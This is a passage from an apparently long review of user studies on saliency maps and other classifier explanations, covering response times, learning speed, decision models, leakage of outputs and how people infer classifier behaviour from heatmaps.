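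It also gives only averages, and times of this kind tend to vary a lot from person to person. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), which studies explanations for a different kind of AI system, does include a control group and report the spread. People who received the explanations being tested took an average of 3.55 minutes per scenario (standard deviation 2.57), and the control group took 3.68 minutes (standard deviation 3.09). The averages differ by about eight seconds, while individual times typically differ from the average by more than two minutes. The paper presents the lack of a significant difference as a sign that explanations add no processing time, but with this much variation the study could have missed a moderate increase.

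If individual times in the 2022 experiment had a standard deviation of 70% of their average, roughly as in that study, the difference between the Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad groups on Leaves would have a standard error of about 40 seconds. The actual difference is 114 seconds, almost three times as large, so it is probably real even though it is the widest gap among the six methods. A 40-second gap between two methods would be very weak evidence of a real difference. The true standard deviation may well be smaller, because each person's time is a total over a whole session, which averages out some slow and fast moments.

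SmoothGrad participants spent 114 seconds (74%) longer on the leaves than Grad-CAM participants but were only slightly more accurate, averaging 85.0% correct instead of 82.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For someone who mainly wants to save time, Grad-CAM looks like the better choice on these pictures, although SmoothGrad did better in the significance tests.

The total time also doesn't show how participants divided it between training and testing. Counting the three attention checks, each participant saw 39 images, 15 for training and 24 for testing, so 168.9 seconds comes to a little over four seconds per image, including any scrolling and pauses. Someone who spent eight seconds on each training image and two on each test question would finish in about 168 seconds. So would someone who spent two seconds on each training image and almost six on each test question. The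 first person would have studied carefully and then found the test easy, while the second would have read the maps quickly and been unsure what to predict.

People saw no maps with the 24 test images, so a method's total time depends heavily on how they behaved after the explanations ended. Someone who finished quickly may have found the rule, or may have given up and clicked through for the flat payment.

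It is also unclear when the timer started. Colin and colleagues say the session lasted roughly five to eight minutes, but even the slowest group on Leaves averaged only four and a half. The recorded times may exclude the practice round and the quiz, which came before the main experiment. Excluding them would be sensible, but it would make the times hard to compare with those from other studies.

### Speed measured in examples

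The accuracy figures are better evidence of speed than the recorded times, because they include a baseline group. On Leaves, the baseline group reached 78.6% after 15 images, and five of the six map groups did at least that well after five images. These figures suggest that most kinds of map let people reach the same accuracy with a third as many examples.

On Husky vs. Wolf, the baseline group, which saw no maps, never scored above 66.2%. Four of the six map groups beat that after only five images, with the Grad-CAM group at 77.6%. The baseline group scored lower after 15 images than the Grad-CAM group did after five, and it isn't clear that 50 would have been enough to catch up.

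Most of Grad-CAM's benefit came early. The Grad-CAM group led the baseline group by 22 percentage points after five images, 20 after ten and 21 after fifteen. Both groups improved after the first session, but the lead didn't grow, as it should have if people needed many maps before they could make sense of them. In the wolf task, a few blurry heatmaps seem to have been enough for many people to notice the snow.

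On the fox images, however, the groups shown saliency maps did not reach the baseline group's accuracy with fewer examples. This is unsurprising because the maps did not help people predict on those images.

Each of these percentages comes from about 210 answers, so the standard error would be about 3 points if the answers were independent. The true error is larger because each person gave several answers, and somebody who has spotted the snow will get most of the pictures right. The Grad-CAM group's score in its first session on the wolves was 11 points above the baseline group's best, which is still hard to attribute to chance. A group that barely matched 78.6% on the leaves could really be several points behind.

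The five successes on Leaves are also not fully independent, because all of them are measured against the baseline group's score in its last session. If by chance the baseline group scored 4 points lower in that session than it normally would, this alone would make all five map groups look faster.

Comparing one group's first session with another's third causes other problems. The test pictures differed between sessions, and the first seven may have been easier than the last seven. Participants could also consult only the five training examples from the current session. In the first session, those were all the examples they had studied, but by the third they had to remember the other ten, so "fifteen examples" overstates what the baseline group had to work with.

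A comparison within the first session avoids both problems. After five leaves each, the baseline group was at 70%, and five of the six map groups were at least 8 points higher. This supports the claim that maps helped people early on. The claim that maps cut the number of examples needed by two thirds is less well supported, and it is only a rough estimate because the experiment took measurements only at 5, 10 and 15 images.

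### Finding the moment a person learns the rule

Group averages can also make learning look gradual, when people often learn rules all at once. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, demonstrate this with 50 simulated learners. Each one jumps from guessing to near-perfect accuracy in a single step, but at a different time, so the group's average accuracy rises smoothly.

To see sudden jumps in learning, psychologists line up learners at the moment each reached a fixed level of accuracy, then compare their performance before and after it. This is called a backward learning curve. Smith and Ell drew one for people sorting striped patterns by a simple rule. They averaged 56% correct before reaching the criterion and 97% afterwards, and the change took place between one block of six trials and the next. The method exaggerates jumps somewhat, because a high score just before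 the criterion would have counted towards reaching it, but simulations showed that this accounts for almost none of the change.

Trabasso and Bower describe an older explanation of such jumps in *Component learning*. In their account, a learner tries one feature after another, such as colour or shape, and solves the problem "suddenly" on starting to attend consistently to the right one. Until then, people in their experiments stayed at 50% correct. A saliency map could shorten the search by drawing attention to the snow before the learner has tried the ears, the eyes and the fur.

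If the wolf rule works like this, Grad-CAM's 77.6% is an average over people who had found the snow and people who had not, so it does not mean that the typical person had learned most of the rule. Suppose, in line with the striped patterns, that people score 55% before they find the snow and 96% after. Then about 55% of the Grad-CAM group had found it after five images, and about 75% after ten. In the baseline group, almost nobody would have found it after five images, and about a quarter would have after ten. These figures are rough, since an error of 3 points in accuracy shifts the share by about 7 points. People may learn the leaf rule more gradually, because a rule about veins or edges is harder to put into words.

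A published average can be the same whether half the people know the rule or everybody half knows it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, came closer to separating these cases by recording every prediction during learning. They used wavy curves instead of photographs, with a heatmap over the part that determined the category, and told people the right answer after each prediction. Among the 51 people whose heatmaps marked exactly the right place, average accuracy was reliably above chance by the seventh trial.

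In the test after 20 training trials, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, but many of the others stayed near chance. Seven trials is therefore only the point at which the group average became distinguishable from guessing. Participants also saw the heatmap while predicting, unlike those in the 2022 test, so the figure doesn't carry over to the 2022 wolf task.

A more direct measure is trials to criterion, the number of examples each person needs to reach a set level of accuracy. An experiment on saliency maps could show participants a new photograph without a map, ask them to predict the classifier's output, and then reveal that output, with the map for one group and without it for the baseline group. Each person would continue with new photographs until they made, say, ten correct predictions in a row or had seen 60 photographs. The number of examples needed would be the count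 up to the start of the successful run. The total time spent on those examples, with study and answering timed separately, would give the seconds needed. Because this measures the time everyone takes to reach the same accuracy, participants could no longer appear faster by rushing and making more mistakes.

The criterion has to be strict because people can easily pass a lenient one by guessing. With two categories, someone who guesses has about an 11% chance of getting at least five out of six right, and an almost 70% chance of doing so at least once in ten blocks of six. The chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row somewhere in 60 trials is only about 2.5%. It rises to around 13% for someone who gets 60% right without knowing the rule, as the baseline group did on the foxes. However, people who know the rule but occasionally slip will take longer to pass a strict criterion.

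Some people will never meet the learning criterion, and leaving them out can reverse the result. In a visual task reported in *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates*, 24 of 41 people reached and held 80% correct, 15 never did, and two were borderline. Seven of the 24 were above 80% from the start, apparently because they had already seen the pictures in an earlier task.

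Averaging over only the successful learners can make maps appear to slow people down even when they help. Suppose 10 of 30 people learn a rule without maps, after 12 examples on average. With maps, the same ten need 8, and ten others who would otherwise have failed succeed after 24. The average rises from 12 to 16, although the maps helped everyone whose result changed. Reporting the share of all participants who have reached the criterion after each number of examples avoids this problem. It would also show whether maps make quick learners quicker or mainly help people who would otherwise never have noticed the snow.

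## Experiments that time people's responses to visual explanations

Timing each answer separately avoids one weakness of the 2022 timing table, which combines study, testing and pauses in a single total. But quick answers are still hard to interpret, because people can answer quickly when an explanation has made the classifier's behaviour obvious, when they already knew the answer, or when they have given up.

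In *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, Schmidt and Biessmann treated speed and accuracy as signs of understanding in text classification tasks. Annotators sorted book descriptions into nine categories, or film reviews into positive and negative, with or without an explanation of the classifier's output. They never saw the output itself. The researchers measured the information transfer rate in bits per second and report that explanations more than doubled productivity, apparently meaning this rate.

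A higher information rate doesn't necessarily mean that people worked faster. With two equally common categories, a person who matches the classifier on 75% of items conveys about 0.19 bits per answer, and a person who matches it on 90% conveys about 0.53. If both take four seconds per answer, the second person's rate is almost three times the first's. We therefore can't tell from a score that combines speed and accuracy whether an explanation saved time.

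Schmidt and Biessmann also propose a measure of trust. They divide the rate at which people's answers convey the classifier's outputs by the rate at which the answers convey the correct labels, so a ratio above 1 means that people lean towards the classifier even where it is wrong. The ratio doesn't account for the time people spend deciding, although Schmidt and Biessmann write that it does. Both rates come from the same answers, so both are divided by the same average time, which cancels out. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues that the ratio measures agreement rather than reliance. A person who would have given the same answer anyway agrees with the classifier without relying on it.

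### Naming emotions in masked faces

Biessmann and Refiano (2019) applied the same premise to images in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*. They took photographs of happy and angry faces and hid all but the pixels that an attribution method ranked as most important to a classifier's output. Sixty-two people on Amazon Mechanical Turk then named the emotion or chose "I don't know".

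The experiment compared three attribution methods. The first was the plain gradient. The second, Guided Backpropagation, also computes a gradient but passes only positive signals back through the network. The third, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output value among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

Participants saw each masked face ten times in a row, with 5% of its pixels visible at first, then 6, 8, 11, 15, 19, 26, 34, 45 and finally 60%. With ten faces, three methods and ten levels of masking, each person gave 300 answers.

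Guided Backpropagation gave the highest accuracy and plain gradients the lowest. The differences were largest with about 15% of the pixels visible, and they disappeared above 45%, where people recognised the emotion with every method. With between 6 and 15% visible, people were almost twice as likely to name an emotion at all with Guided Backpropagation as with plain gradients. The true differences may be larger, because each face apparently appeared once with every method, so by a face's second series, a participant had already seen it with 60% of its pixels showing.

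Response time depended mainly on how much of the face was visible. People answered quickly when almost all of it was hidden, slightly more slowly when about 15% was visible, and faster again as more appeared. Biessmann and Refiano attribute the slowest answers to the effort of interpreting the picture, and the quick answers to mostly hidden faces to people realising they had no chance of being correct.

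This casts doubt on the premise that speed indicates understanding, since people were fast both when they could see the emotion and when they had no idea what it was. Repetition also made responses faster, because someone who had recognised a smile at 19% only had to press the same button again at 26%.

Although Guided Backpropagation was the most successful method, participants who saw 6 to 19% of the pixels tended to repeat the classifier's wrong answers about faces more often with it than with the other methods. Biessmann and Refiano interpret this as a harmful bias towards the classifier.

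A less worrying explanation is that people made more errors because Guided Backpropagation led them to name an emotion more often. There were only two emotions, so anyone who misnamed a face that the classifier also got wrong agreed with the classifier. If 30% of the emotions named at this level of masking were wrong, there would be 9 errors when 30 people out of 100 named one and 18 when 60 did. The number of shared errors would double even if the explanation hadn't pulled anyone towards the classifier. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need the error rate among only the answers that named an emotion.

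Naming the emotion in a face is a different task from learning the classifier's decision rule. Participants had to say which emotion the face showed, and they already knew what a smile looks like. The classifier was much worse at this than they were. On the collection's 114 happy and angry photographs, it was right about 59% of the time, while always answering "happy" would have been right 61% of the time. A person who named every emotion correctly would therefore have given the same answer as the classifier on only about 59% of those photographs.

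The ranking of the methods has the same limitation. A method that uncovers the mouth first will help people recognise a smile, even if the classifier ignores mouths.

### Explanations shown for a fraction of a second

Experiments can also study speed by limiting how long people can look. *SketchXplain* proposes replacing heatmaps with line drawings and tests how much people take in when they see each one briefly. The researchers recruited 466 people, of whom 176 passed a screening test. Each participant completed 72 trials. In each trial, they saw a cross for one second, random lines for 100 milliseconds, a picture of a face for between 33.3 and 166.7 milliseconds, and then more random lines. They then chose one of six expressions and up to three facial cues, such as a wrinkled nose. A pilot with 80 people showed pictures for up to 500 milliseconds but found no significant differences beyond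 166.7.

The pictures were of six kinds:

- the original photograph
- a Grad-CAM heatmap on its own
- the photograph with its less important regions hidden
- a simple outline of the facial features
- a sketch from an earlier program, CLIPasso, which draws the photograph without regard to what the classifier used
- the new kind of sketch, which emphasises the lines that the classifier's output is supposed to depend on

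Guessing would match the classifier's label 16.7% of the time. At 33.3 milliseconds, people matched the label significantly more often with the outlines and the new sketches than with the photograph, which probably contains too much detail to take in so fast. With longer exposures, they did best with the photograph. They did worst with the heatmaps, the only pictures they did not read more accurately when they had longer to look. Most people who saw a heatmap answered "neutral", whatever the expression.

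This is weak evidence against saliency maps as people normally use them, because the heatmaps appeared without the photograph. A heatmap can highlight the mouth without showing whether it is smiling. The researchers left out the photograph so that people couldn't read the expression directly from it, and people did better when the important regions of the photograph remained visible. More time would not have made the heatmaps helpful on their own. In a separate study, 19 people looked at the same kinds of pictures for as long as they liked, and they generally found the heatmaps unhelpful too.

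The sketches also had a built-in advantage, because the program adjusts their lines until the drawing resembles both the photograph and the name of the predicted expression, as scored by a model that compares pictures with text. A drawing tuned to look "happy" should be easy to read as happy, regardless of why the classifier chose that label. The researchers acknowledge that participants reported what a picture conveyed, which is different from predicting the classifier's output. The experiment therefore measured how quickly a picture can communicate a label. It did not test whether someone who has seen 20 such sketches could predict the classifier's label for a new photograph.

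### Decision times with chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) found that saliency maps can also slow people down in a medical task. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained to read chest X-rays, but not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Each person judged 20 X-rays in each of four conditions, in random order.

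| Explanation | Average time per X-ray | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the suggestion | 36.0 s | |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 39.6 s | 10% |
| Written explanation | 42.8 s | 19% |
| Heatmap and written explanation | 43.1 s | 20% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one between the last two rows. The averages leave out the 5.1% of cases that took more than two minutes, in which participants had probably been interrupted.

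A heatmap added 3.6 seconds per X-ray, or six minutes over 100 X-rays. Averaged over all cases, none of the explanations changed accuracy significantly, but they did affect it in particular cases. Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. When good explanations accompanied correct suggestions and poor explanations accompanied wrong ones, the heatmap and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points over the suggestion alone. When good heatmaps accompanied wrong suggestions and poor heatmaps accompanied correct ones, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

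Participants with written explanations generally took about three seconds longer than those with heatmaps, but they were 6.2 points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. They seem to have spent the extra time reading the explanations and then believed them. If they had noticed something wrong, we might expect them to spend longer on explanations that contained more errors, but they did not take significantly longer over these.

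Participants rated how useful each explanation was, but had nothing to rate when they saw only the suggestion. If the timer ran until they entered the rating, some of the 3.6-second increase was time spent rating. This couldn't explain why text took longer than heatmaps, since participants rated both.

This experiment measured how much a heatmap hinders someone using the AI system's advice, which is relevant to a hospital. Like the face experiments, it did not ask people to predict what the system would do, so it provides little evidence about how quickly anyone learns a decision rule.

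### How evidence and caution set response time

The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of simple choices between two options, can be used to work out how an explanation could affect response time. It represents a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts towards the correct answer on average, but it also fluctuates randomly. The person responds when the total reaches a fixed distance from zero in either direction, and gives the wrong answer if it gets that far in the wrong direction first.

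Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, use this model to simulate people who predict a classifier's output from explanations of tabular data, such as the chemical measurements of a wine. If $e$ is the strength of the evidence, $a$ the distance the total must travel and $s$ the amount of random noise, the probability of a correct answer and the average decision time are approximately

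$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2ae/s^2}}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{e}\tanh\left(\frac{ae}{s^2}\right).$$

In the first formula, the $e$ raised to a power is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The distance $a$ is the threshold that represents a person's caution.

One kind of explanation in the study lists how much each measurement adds to or subtracts from the classifier's score. Bin Rawshan and colleagues calculate the strength of the evidence by dividing the size of the net total by the sum of the sizes of the individual contributions. Suppose a wine's alcohol content adds 3 to the score for "high quality" and its acidity subtracts 1. The net total is 2 and the sizes add up to 4, so $e$ is 0.5. If the acidity added 1 instead, both measurements would point the same way and $e$ would be 1. With the noise set to 1 and time in seconds, the formulas give these results for a hasty and a careful person:

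| Evidence | Caution | Correct answers | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 (hasty) | 73% | 0.92 s |
| 0.5 | 2 (careful) | 88% | 3.05 s |
| 1 | 1 (hasty) | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 1 | 2 (careful) | 98% | 1.93 s |

If people's caution stays the same, stronger evidence makes them both faster and more accurate, as Schmidt and Biessmann assume. But differences in caution can reverse the ranking, as with the hasty and careful participants in the earlier example. An explanation might itself make people more cautious, perhaps because it looks technical.

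How cautious people are also depends on how much they value their time. In the simulation, a person decides in the way that maximizes the probability of being right minus a penalty for each second spent. With evidence of 0.5, being careful raises accuracy by 15 percentage points but takes about 2.1 seconds longer, so it is worthwhile only for someone who values a second at less than about 7 points of accuracy. An online worker on a flat fee and a doctor looking for pneumonia could easily choose differently, even if they understood the explanation equally well.

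The model also helps to make sense of the masked faces. As the evidence shrinks towards zero, accuracy falls to 50% and the average decision time rises towards $a^2/s^2$, which is four seconds for the careful person. So if caution stayed the same, people should have been slowest when they could see only 5% of the pixels. They were quick instead, which suggests that they stopped looking for evidence. In the model, that means a very low threshold. Someone with no evidence and a caution of 0.5 answers after a quarter of a second on average, faster than anyone in the table. (The comparison is loose, because the model has no "I don't know" button.)

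Reading also takes time. Bin Rawshan and colleagues add one second for each item read and two seconds for each mental calculation. Suppose an explanation takes one extra second to read but doubles the evidence available to the careful person. Decision time falls from 3.05 to 1.93 seconds, and the extra reading brings the total to 2.93 seconds. Accuracy rises from 88% to 98%, but an experimenter who looked only at response times would conclude that the explanation made almost no difference.

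These times are calculated rather than measured. Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared their full model, which also covers memory and the choice of strategy, with the answers of 340 people. It closely reproduced average accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91 across 12 conditions. They did not fit the model to response times, and they describe their time estimates as coarse. Their formula for evidence doesn't apply to heatmaps, because a heatmap doesn't list contributions for the viewer to add up. But with heatmaps too, the same response time can come from many combinations of evidence, caution and reading.

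### Making response times informative

Researchers can partly separate evidence from caution if they report accuracy and decision time for the same answers. Solving the two formulas for the evidence, again with the noise set to 1, gives

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{(2P-1)\,\ln\frac{P}{1-P}}{2T}}.$$

The formula gives 0.5 both for the hasty person, who is right 73% of the time after 0.92 seconds, and for the careful person, who is right 88% of the time after 3.05 seconds. It correctly shows that they had equally good evidence, which neither accuracy nor response time would show alone.

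The formula works only under fairly strict conditions. $T$ must exclude the time people spend reading the explanation and pressing a button. The decision should also be quick and consist of a single step, which rules out a 40-second judgement of an X-ray. The formula fails for people who get everything right, because their estimated evidence becomes infinite.

The answers must also depend on the explanation. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ensured this by inventing aliens with unfamiliar food preferences and illnesses. Participants had to rely on written rules, not prior knowledge, to answer questions such as which food a system would recommend to an alien. The researchers timed each answer and systematically varied the rules. Introducing newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeating terms did. If people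 answer two versions of such a question equally accurately, the version they answer faster can reasonably be considered easier to use.

That still measures how easily people can apply an explanation in front of them. To find out whether people have learned a classifier's rule from saliency maps, researchers would have to time each prediction in a test like the 2022 one, with the maps hidden and some images that the classifier gets wrong. Someone who quickly predicts "wolf" for an obvious husky in snow has probably learned that the classifier goes by the background.

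## Experiments in which the map stays visible while people predict the classifier

In these experiments, unlike the 2022 one, the map stays on screen during the test. This is closer to how engineers and doctors use maps, but it makes a correct prediction harder to interpret. Someone who predicts "wolf" while looking at the photograph's map may know the classifier's rule, or may have inferred the label from that map.

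### How a map can give away the answer

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe an extreme case for text, a "Trojan explanation" that highlights the first word when the classifier gives one output and the second word when it gives the other. They add that genuine explanations can also leak the output, so a high score while the explanation is visible doesn't distinguish good explanations from trivial ones.

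Saliency maps can contain such a code by accident. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) examined methods that train two networks together. The first takes the whole image as input and selects the pixels that supposedly matter, and the second predicts the category from those pixels alone. On handwritten digits, the second network was right 96% of the time even when the first could select only one pixel. A single pixel reveals very little about a digit's shape. The first network had already classified the digit and was encoding its category in the position of the selected pixel.

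The six methods in the 2022 experiment don't train a pair of networks, but ordinary maps can leak in a milder way. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that methods such as Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which compute a map for one chosen category, can make that category look more likely than it is. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain". The full note implies a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital, but a reader who sees only the highlighted words, which omit "denies", might put it at 80%. Similarly, Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so its map for "wolf" could highlight the snow and omit a collar that counted against "wolf". If the classifier's output is "wolf", this omission makes people more likely to predict it correctly.

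A prediction test can rank explanations badly if they can score well by giving away the classifier's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports one experiment in which language models predicted a text classifier's outputs with the category names disguised. A dummy explanation that only named the predicted category beat every real explanation method.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a correction for written explanations. An explanation leaks if it is enough to guess the output without seeing the input. The correction calculates the benefit separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, then averages the two results with equal weight. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 35 points, while the other 20 lower it by 10. The plain average gain is 26 points, and the adjusted gain is 12.5.

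The same paper doesn't treat leakage as a fault in itself, since human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one data set and 97% in another. A good explanation can give away the answer, as in "It has snow behind it, like the other wolves." Researchers could run the check on heatmaps by showing the map without the photograph, as the *SketchXplain* experiment did with faces.

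### Maps beside the examples only

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) let people consult saliency maps while predicting the classifier's output. This avoided leakage because the maps appeared only beside example images, which stayed on screen, and never beside the image whose classification people were predicting.

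The 64 participants had a technical background. They predicted whether a classifier would detect a particular animal in each of 14 test images. The animal was a cat in half of the tasks and a horse in the other half. Participants could study 12 similar examples: six correct detections, three images in which the classifier had missed the animal, and three false alarms. Half of the participants saw maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation, and half saw bar charts of the classifier's ten highest scores. These halves overlapped, so the four groups saw only maps, only charts, both, or neither. Participants earned a bonus of 50 pence for each correct prediction.

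People who saw the maps predicted the classifier correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one image out of 14. The scores had no significant effect, and neither maps nor scores made people more confident.

Even 60.7% is a poor result, because a person who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. The classifier reported the animal in ten of the 14 images, including four false alarms. People could have seen a hint in the examples that "yes" was the more common answer, since the classifier had also reported the animal in nine of those 12.

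Alqaraawi and colleagues give the accuracy on each kind of image for everyone together, and the accuracy on the classifier's errors apparently for the people with maps. Because the two halves were the same size, the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| Test images | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections (6) | 79% | 80% |
| False alarms (4) | 45% | 49% |
| Misses (4) | 30% | 44% |

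Nearly all of the benefit came from images that the classifier got wrong, especially the misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about the different kinds of image, because they didn't fully balance the order of the tasks and included no images in which the classifier correctly reported no animal. There were also only four images of each kind.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people said about the classifier. Before each prediction, participants listed features they thought it was sensitive to. Features that a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle, made up 83.9% of those listed by participants with maps and 54.6% of those listed by participants without maps. The participants without maps more often mentioned the background, the colours or the picture quality.

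This shows that people noticed what the maps highlighted, but not that they were right, because nobody checked whether the classifier depended on the features they named. If poor lighting caused some of the misses, the maps may have distracted people from the real reason, because highlighting pixels can't show that an image is too dark. Maps of the missed animals also highlighted very little, and an observer can't tell from a nearly blank map what would have made the classifier detect the animal.

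### Guessing the classifier's mistakes

*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) found that people were worse at identifying a classifier's wrong label for an image when they could see saliency maps of that image. In the experiments, 150 online workers saw a photograph with its correct label, learned that a classifier had mislabelled it, and tried to pick the label the classifier had given it from five options. The other four options were chosen at random from the remaining ImageNet categories. Some workers also saw five maps of the photograph: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three from a method that looks for the small part of an image that is enough to preserve the classifier's output.

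In the first experiment, workers' accuracy was 73% with maps and 81% without. The two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second, stricter experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, and no worker took part in both. Accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without, compared with 20% for guessing. The difference between conditions was again significant.

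Shen and Huang sorted the classifier's errors by their probable cause. The table shows the main kinds in the second experiment.

| Probable cause of the error | Images | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object looks like something else | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| The classifier saw only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| It labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
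| It relied on the background | 18 | 41% | 59% |

Almost all of the overall loss comes from questions about lookalikes. When the alternatives are random, these questions are easy without a map. If the options for a mislabelled husky are "wolf", "teapot", "canoe", "violin" and "bus", people can choose "wolf" without knowing how the classifier works, so a map can only distract them from the resemblance.

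The result for background errors is more troubling, because these errors resemble the snow problem, where Grad-CAM helped so much in 2022. Only 18 images had such errors, though the first experiment found a similar gap. A likely reason is that participants in 2022 could compare several maps and notice the snow in each, whereas Shen and Huang describe no training phase. A newcomer who sees one map of a bathroom with the tiles highlighted doesn't learn from it that the classifier associates bathrooms with "shower curtain".

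Shen and Huang showed all five maps together, so their experiments didn't test whether one good map would have helped. Five conflicting maps may be worse than any one of them alone. Workers earned five cents per photograph, which gave them little reason to look closely.

### Picking the classifier's output from four maps

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) removed the category names so that people had to rely on the explanations. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In the main task, participants saw a photograph with four possible predictions, each represented only by its explanation, and chose the one that seemed correct. For the two heatmap methods, participants also chose the one they thought the classifier had predicted, which is forward simulation with the map in view.

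The two methods were Grad-CAM and BagNet. BagNet is a classifier that scores small patches of a photograph separately and adds up the results, so its heatmaps show exactly how much each patch contributed. The table gives the percentage of correct choices; guessing would give 25%.

| Method and question | Birds, classifier right | Birds, classifier wrong | ImageNet, classifier right | ImageNet, classifier wrong |
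|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, classifier's output | 69.2 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 35.6 |
| Grad-CAM, correct answer | 71.2 | 26.4 | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| BagNet, classifier's output | 50.4 | 30.0 | 46.8 | 34.0 |
| BagNet, correct answer | 45.6 | 32.0 | 38.4 | 26.0 |

When the classifier misidentified a bird, people used the Grad-CAM maps to identify its output about twice as often as they would have by guessing, but they identified the correct category no more often than by guessing. The maps therefore contained some information about the classifier's output. People could use that information without knowing which features the classifier uses to identify birds, perhaps by choosing the map that looked most convincing. That would not help them predict its output with the maps hidden.

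People can fail to predict a classifier even when its heatmaps show the answer. BagNet always predicts the category whose heatmap has the highest total, so people only had to pick the reddest of four heatmaps. They picked the category BagNet predicted half of the time when it had classified the bird correctly and 30% of the time when it had not. Kim and colleagues conclude that heatmaps for the leading categories look too similar for people to tell apart.

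In a separate task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. When the explanations were Grad-CAM maps of bird images, participants accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to believe a prediction after seeing an explanation for it. The study had no group without explanations, so participants might have been just as trusting if they had seen no maps.

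The sessions with heatmaps averaged a little under seven minutes. Sessions with two other classifiers, which match parts of a photograph to stored image patches, averaged 10.4 and 13.6 minutes. When these classifiers were right, people identified the correct bird 34% and 55% of the time, compared with 71% for Grad-CAM. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that *HIVE* misrepresented how such classifiers work by sorting the patches by category and hiding how strongly each one matched. The longer times are probably better evidence than the accuracy figures, since this simplification should have shortened the task.

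### A theory of what people infer from a map

Maps seem to have helped people predict the classifier's errors in one of these experiments and to have made predictions worse in another. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer a theory that can account for both results. They propose that people start by expecting the classifier to decide as they would. When people see a map, they compare it with the maps they would have drawn to justify each label, and shift their prediction towards the label with the closer match.

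In the experiment, 41 people without saliency maps and 46 with them predicted how a classifier had labelled 89 photographs. The classifier had labelled 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. For each photograph, people chose between the correct label and an alternative. The alternative was the classifier's wrong answer or, if the classifier had been right, a label it often confuses with the correct one. Another 65 people saw the same photographs and marked the regions that mattered for the correct label, and 72 others marked the regions that mattered for the alternative.

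The theory gives the probability that a person who sees photograph $x$ and map $m$ will expect label $c$:

$$P(c \mid m, x) = \frac{P(c \mid x)\,\exp[-\lambda(1 - s_c)]}{\sum_{c'} P(c' \mid x)\,\exp[-\lambda(1 - s_{c'})]}$$

$P(c \mid x)$ is the starting belief, which Yang and colleagues took from the people without maps. The number $\lambda$ sets how much a mismatch counts, and $s_c$ is the similarity between the map and the average drawing $d_c$ for that label:

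$$s_c = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, d_{c,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_{c,i}^2}}$$

It is 1 if the two have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap.

For one of their photographs, people chose between "toaster" and "quill", and the classifier answered "quill". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the photograph has four parts. The first two show the toaster, the third shows the quill and the fourth shows a bare table. People would draw (1, 1, 0, 0) for "toaster" and (0, 0, 1, 0) for "quill". If the classifier's map is (0.5, 0, 1, 0), its similarity is 0.5 / (1.118 × 1.414) ≈ 0.316 to the toaster drawing and 1 / 1.118 ≈ 0.894 to the quill drawing. If $\lambda$ is 3, the better match multiplies the odds of "quill" by $\exp[3 \times (0.894 - 0.316)]$, or about 5.7. Someone who initially gave "quill" a 30% probability would then give it 71%.

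The formula doesn't depend on whether the classifier was right, so the same map would also move people to 71% if the classifier had answered "toaster" based on an unexpected part of the image. In that case, the map would mislead them.

The theory predicts gains on the classifier's errors and losses on its correct answers because people's accuracy without maps differs between the two. Without maps, people expected the classifier to give the correct label 73% of the time, so their predictions matched its output on only about 33% of the photographs it got wrong but 86% of those it got right. Suppose half of all maps double the odds a person gives to the classifier's actual output and the other half halve them. Accuracy of 33% would then become 50% or 20%, an average of 35%, while accuracy of 86% would become 92% or 75%, an average of 84%. When accuracy is already high, a misleading map lowers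 it more than a helpful map raises it, so maps of mixed quality do net harm.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong (59 photographs) | 33% | 47% |
| Classifier right (30 photographs) | 86% | 83% |

The observed gain on errors was larger than in this illustration, so those maps must have helped more often than they misled. The loss on correct answers was 3 points, with a standard error of roughly 4, so it could be zero. Agreement fell on 33 of the 89 photographs.

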